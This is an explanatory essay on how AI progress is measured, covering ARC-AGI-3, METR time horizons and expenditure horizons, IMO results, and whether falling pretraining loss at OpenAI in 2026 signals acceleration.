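Squaring the ratio of baseline actions to the AI's actions makes progress look more sudden. An AI that needs four times as many actions as the baseline scores 6%, one that needs twice as many scores 25%, and one that needs the same number scores 100%. The baseline also leaves out people who gave up. The foundation says humans can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten testers finished each one.

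At launch, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The testers stop a model once it has used five times the typical human number of actions, so any level it finishes earns at least about 4%. Opus therefore failed at least seven-eighths of the levels by weight, which means it mostly failed to learn the games rather than learning them slowly.

### ARC-AGI-3 scores in late 2026

Scores rose from below 1% to 100% within eight months, but part of that rise came from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize uses two. As ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. The September scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the others from Faisal (2026),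 in *ARC Prize 2026*:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the Standard harness, 81.2%.

OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The Decoder reported that the harness threw away the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how keeping the reasoning and condensing the history tripled the score. ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison needs the same set-up for every company. Both positions are reasonable, since they concern different systems. A player that forgets why it made its last move needs extra moves to work it out again, so better memory is a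 learning gain for the model and harness together, but it doesn't show that the model itself has improved. The Standard scores are better evidence of that, and they still rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November.

A harness built for these particular games can exaggerate progress much further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had existing models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happened in the game and use it to plan. When a game scored below 80, they reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. The public games are also easier than the private ones. In the foundation's tests, one harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game.

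The best models now learn these games from less experience than most people do. GPT-6 Astra had already passed the human baseline in September, using fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. This was partly because it did more computation per move, which reduced the experience it needed. On the Standard harness, raising its reasoning effort from medium to the maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. It also cut the cost of the test from about $48,000 to $26,000, because the model finished the games in fewer moves.

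Entrants to the foundation's contest have to work offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports winning scores of 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 and 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, where the winning score a year earlier was 24.03%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard in nine hours on one graphics processor. The entry learns a game by trying a few moves at a time and writing the rules it has confirmed or ruled out into files, which it rereads later. The model's parameters don't change.

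These results don't establish how efficient the models are by Chollet's definition, because counting moves measures new experience during the game but leaves out priors. Someone who has played a thousand puzzle games will also learn the next one quickly. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that two players can use equally few actions without having formed the same ideas about the game. With ARC-AGI-2 nearly solved, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and the new test is meant to require new ideas.

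### Language models and children

Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, so even a child in a talkative household hears fewer than 100 million by age 13. The language model DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as much. In 2023, the psychologist Michael Frank put the gap at four to five orders of magnitude.

That comparison breaks Chollet's rule that both learners should reach the same level of skill. DeepSeek-V3 can write software and translate between dozens of languages, which no 13-year-old can do. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues trained versions of one language model on 1 million to 1 billion words and found that 10 to 100 million were enough to learn most of the grammatical and semantic features they tested. Common-sense knowledge took far more, so the gap is small for grammar but very large for knowledge of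 the world.

The BabyLM contest, which began in 2023, asks entrants to train the best language model they can on 100 million words, or on 10 million in a smaller track. The first winners scored higher on the contest's tests, many of which concern grammar, than models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants tried presenting easy text before hard text, but this mostly didn't help.

The winning models read their text hundreds of times, so they resemble the rereading program in the X-ray example. After the 2024 contest, the organisers found that entries using more training computation generally scored higher. Because the supply of words was fixed, the contest had partly become a test of who could use the most computation, and in 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes through the data.

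More computation can also help a model learn substantially more from the same amount of ordinary text. In 2025 Kim and colleagues at Stanford asked how well a model could learn from 200 million tokens if computing power were unlimited. They trained larger models for more passes, did more to stop them memorising the text, and averaged the predictions of several models. They estimated that this approach could match the usual one with about a fifth of the data. This fivefold saving is far short of a factor of 100,000, though the comparison with children overstates how much is left to explain.

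Children also learn by seeing and touching what people are talking about and by asking questions, none of which a word count includes. In 2024 Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera worn by one small child. The model chose which of four pictures matched a word correctly about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Sight can't fully explain children's efficiency, though, because blind children also become fluent. Evolution may have supplied part of what models have to learn from text, so the difficulty of measuring priors applies here too.

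### The anytime intelligence test

Chollet keeps time out of the definition. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe did the opposite in 2010, when they proposed an intelligence test that depends on how quickly the subject responds. They started from a definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which scores an agent $\pi$ by the reward it can expect in every computable environment $\mu$:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-H(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

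Here $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the expected reward and $H(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments get the most weight. The definition counts moves but not the time between them, so a machine that spends a century on each move can score as high as one that answers in a second.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe thought a practical test had to include time. In real surroundings, a correct response that comes too late may be worthless. Examiners also can't wait indefinitely, and they may not know beforehand whether their subject is very fast or very slow. The test therefore begins with simple environments and short periods. It gradually lengthens the periods, and it makes the environments more complex when the subject does well and simpler when it does badly. They called it an "anytime" test because the examiner can stop at any moment and get an estimate,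 which improves the longer the test runs.

The environments are balanced so that random behaviour earns an average reward of zero. The scoring also penalises waiting, to discourage subjects from protecting a high average by stopping after a lucky start.

Including time in the score mixes speed gains with learning gains. Suppose two agents each need 20 moves to learn an environment, earning nothing on those moves and 1 point on every move after that. One makes one move per second and the other makes ten moves per second. In 100 seconds, the slower agent averages 0.80 points per move and the faster one 0.98, although both needed the same amount of experience to learn. Reporting the number of moves each agent needed to master the environment would show that they learn equally well.

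In 2011 Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave a simplified version of the test to human volunteers and to Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning method that starts with no knowledge. The two scored about the same, although they are clearly not equally intelligent. The environments were randomly generated and looked nothing like the real world, so people's prior knowledge probably helped them little.

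## Comparing AI with people under time and cost limits

A comparison between people and a machine needs some limit on time or spending, and the limit can decide which side does better. Psychologists faced this problem in testing people long before AI. In a *speeded test*, the questions are so easy that anyone would eventually get them right, and the score is the number finished before time runs out. A clerical test might give people three minutes to mark which of 200 pairs of numbers don't match. In a *power test*, the questions become very hard and there is enough time to try them all.

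The same program running on a chip ten times as fast would do far better on a speeded test but no better on a pure power test. Most real exams mix the two. Examiners can roughly estimate the mix by comparing the marks people lose on wrong answers with those they lose on questions they never reach.

People can also trade accuracy for speed. Suppose Ana answers 50 questions and gets 40 right, while Ben answers 40 and gets 38 right. Ana scores higher, but she makes ten mistakes and Ben makes two. She might have matched his accuracy if she had slowed down.

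In 2007 the psychometrician Wim van der Linden published a model that estimates speed and ability separately, from the time each person takes on each question as well as the answer. Without its allowance for guessing, the model is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi(a\theta - b), \qquad \ln T = \beta - \tau + \varepsilon$$

Here $\theta$ is the person's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply the question separates people of higher and lower ability. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns the result into a probability. In the equation for the response time $T$, $\beta$ is how much time the question requires, $\tau$ is the person's speed and $\varepsilon$ is random variation. If a question typically takes 60 seconds for someone with $\tau = 0$, it takes 30 seconds for someone with $\tau = 0.69$. Because $b$ and $\beta$ are separate, a question can be slow but easy,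 like a long addition, or quick but hard, like a riddle.

The model also estimates how speed and ability correlate across a population. More able people may be faster or slower, and neither result contradicts the speed-accuracy trade-off, which occurs within one person. Van der Linden assumes that each person works at a steady speed throughout the test, so $\theta$ is the person's ability at that speed. An AI model run at three effort settings would therefore look like three different test-takers. To find out how one AI model trades time for accuracy, testers need to run it at a range of budgets.

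### The mathematical olympiad from 2024 to 2026

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad get two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. They solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for others, and people first translated the problems into a formal language. In 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five problems within contest time, working from the problems as ordinarily written, and scored 35 points, enough for gold. In July 2026 AFP reported that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had scored 100%. NDTV reported seven perfect scores among the 666 human contestants.

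The 2024 and 2025 results differ in time as well as score, so the rise from 28 to 35 points understates the improvement. Under the contest's rules, a solution that took three days would have earned no points. But the problems were different each year, and a one-problem difference could partly reflect which topics came up.

The time limit also restricts people much more than machines. A contestant works alone for four and a half hours, while a company can run 1,000 copies of a model in parallel and fit 4,500 hours of machine work, more than six months, into the same session. Meeting the time limit is weak evidence of efficiency, because a company can do it by paying for more chips. Now that some systems get perfect scores, the contest can distinguish them only by time and cost.

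### How the time horizon works

METR's *time horizon* uses human time as a measure of how difficult a task is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task.
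2. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools and software to run it, makes six attempts at each task.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50%. METR reads off an 80% horizon in the same way.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of human time $t$, which can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

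where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is now the steepness of the curve. With $h$ at 5 hours and $\beta$ at 0.86, the agent has an 80% chance on one-hour tasks and a 20% chance on 25-hour tasks.

A five-hour horizon means that the AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person five hours, though people often take it to mean that the AI can work on its own for five hours. METR says AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code faster but largely because they take fewer steps. A chip twice as fast would halve the agent's working time and leave its horizon unchanged, unless a time limit had cut off some attempts. Token limits can also lower a measured horizon, as AISI's cyber tests showed.

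A five-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the AI can do any five-hour job. The tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, and the human testers start without background knowledge, like new hires. Someone who already knows the project would often finish sooner.

The horizon also depends on both which tasks a model can solve and how consistently it solves them. In the evaluation that put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, METR found that the model succeeded every time on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A later model could get a longer horizon by solving some of the tasks that GPT-5 always failed or by becoming more consistent on those with mixed results.

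### Long tasks and hard tasks

METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or copies of a model could split the work. Its long tasks, such as debugging a system where each repair uncovers another fault, have parts that depend on each other.

Even a task of this kind can be long without being especially hard. Suppose it is a chain of one-hour steps, the agent has a 90% chance of completing each, and one failure ruins the whole task. The agent's 50% horizon is then about 6.6 hours. If its success rate per step rises to 95%, its horizon roughly doubles to 13.5 hours, entirely because it has become more reliable at the same kinds of steps. Ord argued in 2025 that such a constant failure rate fitted METR's data fairly well.

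Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. The chain therefore can't be the full explanation, because it would make a 30-minute task clearly harder than a 2-minute one. The finding also means that raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour. Much of that 17-fold rise covered a range where tasks barely got harder for AI.

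Human data is also weakest for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced the 228-task set, in which 31 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. Since 2023, horizons had doubled every 165 days on the earlier set of 170 tasks and every 131 days on the new set, though the models were mostly the same.

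The trend seems to be more reliable than the individual horizons. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for several kinds of error in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a consistent error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's human times also leave out failed attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are if slower people tend to give up. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The trend could still be distorted if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because those tasks would look too short and recent models' horizons would be too low.

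By early 2026 the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and within weeks it had reached half that. In May METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

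In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, which is a reasoning gain by the definition used here. METR couldn't use these tasks to find an upper limit to the model's abilities, but on a separate, more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

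### METR's November 2026 update

METR's next version of the chart added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It appeared in November with a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new task set are estimates, so the problem with the eight-hour tasks now affects more of the scale.

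Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI for its researchers to use, but the researchers considered none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports from MIT Technology Review's coverage. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's ratings of their test design did improve over the year, from "clearly below the bar" for earlier models to "borderline above the bar" for Opus 5.5. The bar must be lower than actual usefulness, since METR's researchers wanted none of the designs.

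One likely reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning is hard to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where no program can check the answer. But there are few judgement tasks, and people have to grade them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, so it isn't yet clear whether models are catching up on judgement at the same rate after a delay, or more slowly.

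### Naam's objection

The day after the update, the author and investor Ramez Naam argued that the time-horizon chart badly overstates what AI can do in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the chart with data that OpenAI and Google had published on tasks inside the companies. At 80% success, METR's trend implies horizons for the same models that are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Google's figure was about nine minutes, according to Faisal, so METR's trend implies about six hours. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

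Other evidence supports the direction of the gap. OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. METR says its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, and has found that AI scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

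The size of the gap is less certain. Naam didn't have METR measurements for these models, so he inferred their horizons from an index of benchmark scores. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length, such as those caused by a missing password or an impossible request. Suppose that 15% of tasks are impossible for the agent from earlier, which had a 50% horizon of 5 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, it must now succeed on 94% of the possible ones, which it does only for tasks of up to 12 minutes. Its 80% horizon falls fivefold, while its 50% horizon falls only to about 3.3 hours. Naam discusses impossible tasks among the objections to his argument. With these invented numbers, they could explain a factor of five, leaving much of the factor of 33 unexplained.

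Background knowledge may explain more of the gap. METR times people who are new to a task. If the companies' figures use the times of staff who know the project, the same job counts as much shorter in their data. Those staff times are more useful for deciding what work to give an AI, and a gap this large is a good reason not to read METR's chart as a forecast for ordinary jobs. The gap is weaker evidence against the trend on checkable tasks, which is all the original chart measured.

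### The expenditure horizon

A time horizon can also be measured without giving the AI and the person the same budget, and the budget can change which of them does better. METR's RE-Bench (2024) gave AI agents and human experts the same seven research engineering tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

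In July 2026 METR proposed measuring where the two curves cross. The *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which people become more cost-effective than the AI. If $s_A$ is the AI's capability curve and $s_H$ is the human one, it is

$$\sup\{x \ge 0 : s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)\}$$

or in other words the largest budget at which the AI still does at least as well. Suppose an agent quickly makes a program 2% faster and then finds nothing more, while human programmers make it 1% faster for every $2,500. The curves cross at $5,000, and anyone with more to spend would do better to hire people.

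Running the agent many times instead does not solve this, which METR explains by comparing improvements to apples. An agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement picks those first, so later runs find few left that it can reach. People can find other kinds, so their progress slows down less.

METR measures the budget in dollars because experiments are a large part of the cost of AI research. A continuous score, such as a percentage speed-up, gives more information per attempt than a pass-or-fail score.

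### The NanoGPT runs

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Because the hardware is fixed, as in AlgoPerf, the gains come from software.

To estimate what human progress costs, METR interviewed two leading contestants about six of their records. The contestants had spent about 140 hours on these records, much of it on ideas that failed, and the records added up to a 9.8% improvement. METR also had a language model estimate the work behind every record from its code, then scaled up the estimates because they were lower than the contestants' own. This gave about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

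The agents started from a record of 85.56 seconds. METR spent up to about $10,000 on each of six models over five days. In most runs, experiments on the chips accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were the two models at $0, although both had appeared to make progress during their runs. Training times vary randomly, so an agent that tries many versions and keeps the fastest will tend to keep a lucky one. If each timing has a random error of 0.3%, the best of 100 changes that have no effect will look about 0.75% faster on average. When METR timed the two models' final programs again, neither was faster than the starting point. METR ran at least 40 timings of each version reported as progress during the runs, and four models still had real gains.

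The largest speed-ups were about 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The other changes, such as stopping training as soon as the loss touched the target, were too fragile. Most of the acceptable changes were small adjustments to settings, but the maintainer particularly liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which the model found by examining its own training logs.

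The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the assumed cost from $1,000 to $2,500 multiplies Opus 4.8's horizon by 27 and changes which model is ahead. The agent's curve and the human line have similar slopes over part of their range, so a small change in the human line's slope greatly shifts the point where they cross. The $14,400 figure is also more than METR spent on the run, so using it means assuming the agent would have found nothing more with the extra money.

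The true human cost could well be above $2,500, because the estimate leaves out the research papers that inspired some records and the time contestants spent discussing ideas. It also excludes chip costs, which were $3,000 to $4,000 in total for each of the two contestants, while the agents' budgets include them. Both omissions make the agents look worse by comparison. But the agents may have seen similar work in training, and METR found contaminated training data when it started some runs from an older record.

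Even the longest horizon at $2,500 is small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human labour that METR estimates went into the contest. The runs don't show how much faster a person could progress with an agent's help. Newer models may also do considerably better. By September, METR (2026) was using a low-budget version of the speedrun to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

### When AI does better at every budget

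The expenditure horizon is a finite number only while people overtake the AI at some budget. METR expects that the AI will eventually score higher than people at every budget. Further improvements in the AI then can't increase the horizon.

A ratio of costs still works in that case:

$$\frac{\text{human cost of reaching a score}}{\text{AI cost of reaching the same score}}$$

If a 1% speed-up costs $2,500 with people and $50 with an AI, the ratio is 50, and it rises to 100 if the AI's cost falls to $25. The ratio may differ from one score to another, so testers have to state which score they used. METR also suggests reporting the AI's returns without a human comparison, for example as dollars per 1% improvement.

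The ratio can't be calculated for some results because there is no human time or cost to compare against. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a central conjecture in discrete geometry that mathematicians had failed to settle. Nobody knows how many hours or dollars a person would have needed. OpenAI instead reported how the model's chance of solving the problem changed with test-time compute, which is a capability curve for a single task.

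## Explaining a change in the pace of AI progress

Comparing two models can show that the newer one is better, but only a longer record can show whether models are improving faster than they used to. People who say that AI is speeding up may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence:

- Models are more able. Testers can check this by giving an old and a new model the same tasks over the same range of budgets.
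- Work gets done faster. The evidence has to come from people doing comparable jobs with and without AI, with some check that quality hasn't dropped.
- Ability is rising at a faster rate. Showing this takes scores on a single scale from at least three dates, and in practice from many more, because scores are noisy.

Suppose the best model's score rises from 100 to 110 in one year and to 120 in the next. Models have improved at a constant rate. The laboratory's staff may have worked twice as fast in the second year and still gained only ten points, because improvements were harder to find. A rise to 140 in the third year would be an acceleration, but the scores alone couldn't show whether faster staff, more chips or a lucky discovery caused it.

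### What pretraining loss measures

Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, which makes long records rare. Pretraining loss, the error a model makes in predicting unseen text before any later training, has lasted better. As a formula, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 40% has a loss of 0.92. *Perplexity* is $e^L$, or 2.5 in this case, as if the model were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. "Log-perplexity" is therefore another name for loss.

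Measuring loss largely excludes thinking time. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers an exam question, but to measure its loss, testers take its probabilities for each next token straight away. OpenAI says chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce perplexity, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Faster chips don't reduce it either, unless a laboratory uses them to train a better model. Loss still partly reflects computation, because a larger model does more arithmetic for each token it predicts. The training text may also include solutions that another model took a long time to work out.

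Loss also doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

### OpenAI's record of 13 models

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the prediction losses of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that progress in prediction drives most other progress in AI, and that companies should use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

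Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined straight lines to these data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model.

The table converts some of OpenAI's figures into the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token, $e^{-L}$, assuming natural logarithms and a loss per token:

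| | Loss | Typical probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

The factor of seven is largely due to how slow the earlier period was. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, and METR's slow line falls by about the same amount from 2022 to early 2026. Nearly all of the early progress therefore came in one step, followed by about three years with little change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by an average of roughly 0.05 a year, and the 2026 rate is about three times that average.

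Progress in the flat years may also have been faster than the figures show. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that they don't correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the new tokenizer splits a file into 950 tokens instead of 1,000. A model that predicts the file exactly as well as before has the same total loss over fewer tokens, so its loss per token rises from 0.90 to 0.95. If uncorrected, this rise would hide some progress before 2026 and make the bend look sharper.

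### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

The most ordinary explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind its own schedule and then caught up. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that public information explains most of the change in pace. By gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 Astra probably came five or six months after Spud, and outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. That left time for a few overlapping runs of increasing size on chips that OpenAI already had.

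On this account, AI need not have contributed to the fall. People had been finding improvements at an ordinary pace and then applied them to a large model all at once. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened but considers it the default explanation unless someone offers a better one.

GPT-4.5 gives some support to the idea that delayed scaling explains the 2026 fall in loss. It came out in February 2025, was larger than its contemporaries and, according to Mowshowitz, had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5. A large enough model could therefore have achieved part of that fall a year earlier. If delayed scaling is the cause, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog. If loss keeps falling by 0.15 a year through 2027, this explanation becomes much less plausible.

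Better data probably contributed too, given how much Patel and Han found it improved small models. But researchers had been making training several times more efficient each year well before 2026, so if that trend simply continued, it would not by itself produce a bend. Steady growth in computing power would not produce one either. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in computation lowers loss by less than the one before, so the line should gradually flatten.

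AI may also have helped with the research. Pachocki forecasts that an avalanche of advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. This suggests he doesn't think one had already happened, but AI could still have sped up coding and experiments in 2026.

The bend could also be partly an artefact, a possibility Toby Ord has raised. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small, but this is a limited problem because every model predicts the same text, so an unusually hard passage raises all of their losses. The bigger problem is that the sample consists of code. If OpenAI began training more heavily on code in 2026, loss on code would fall faster than loss on other text.

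In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 open reasoning models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, correcting for the models' tokenizers. All the material was written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three collections correlated strongly, so code is a reasonable stand-in for other text in general. But the correlation doesn't rule out a change in OpenAI's training data at the time of the bend.

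Broad capability scores show no matching bend in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a reason METR suggested in December, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's models may have improved mainly by learning to use long answers, which raises capability scores but leaves loss unchanged. If those gains slowed just as pretraining picked up, capability could have kept rising steadily throughout. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

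### Kaplan's case for and against loss

Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits for loss and to cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's record, in which loss also falls over time.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He thinks a limit based on loss would have drawbacks that a complete set of rules would need to offset. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Lorica reports that Anthropic sees two problems with limiting pretraining. Companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which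 has its own alignment problems, and they could use the wait to find better ways to train.

Companies could also make their losses artificially high, as Ivanov mentions. Suppose a company alters a model so that it halves the probability of every real token and gives the other half to a meaningless symbol. Its loss rises by $\ln 2$, or 0.69, so a model with a loss of 0.76 would have a loss of 1.45, far worse than GPT-3.5. If the company deletes the symbol whenever it comes up, the model writes as well as before. This is a serious problem for a legal limit but matters much less for a historical record, because OpenAI had little reason to distort the losses of its old models.

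Ivanov tried to measure how much of progress loss misses. He fitted a straight-line formula that predicts an open model's capability score from its loss and its release date:

$$\text{score} = a + b \times \text{loss} + c \times \text{date}$$

The coefficient $c$ is the improvement among models with equal loss. It came to 6.9 points a year, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. About half of the progress (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%) would therefore have continued if loss had stayed fixed. These models came out between January 2025 and July 2026, and Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models. Companies under a limit would also put more effort into everything the limit didn't cover, which could raise that share.

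### The 2024 break in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Ivanov's scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks to put models from different years on one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A companion index for mathematics, which Epoch AI designed to be comparable, estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, much as van der Linden's model does for people taking exams. Testers can therefore compare two models that took different tests by using other models that took both.

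Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon began to rise 40% faster in October of that year. Both dates roughly match the arrival of reasoning models.

It is easy to see a bend in noisy data after the fact, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted later scores from earlier ones. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't show whether progress sped up once or has been speeding up gradually.

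The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. It also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone undetected. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest, so progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

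In 2024, companies used more reinforcement learning while models began to write out their reasoning and use far more computation on each answer. ECI doesn't hold the thinking budget fixed, so the break mixes better thinking with longer thinking. Ord's comparison of two Claude models also mixed these effects before he separated them. We would need capability curves for models from before and after the break to measure how much of it remains at a fixed budget, but most of the older models have only single scores.

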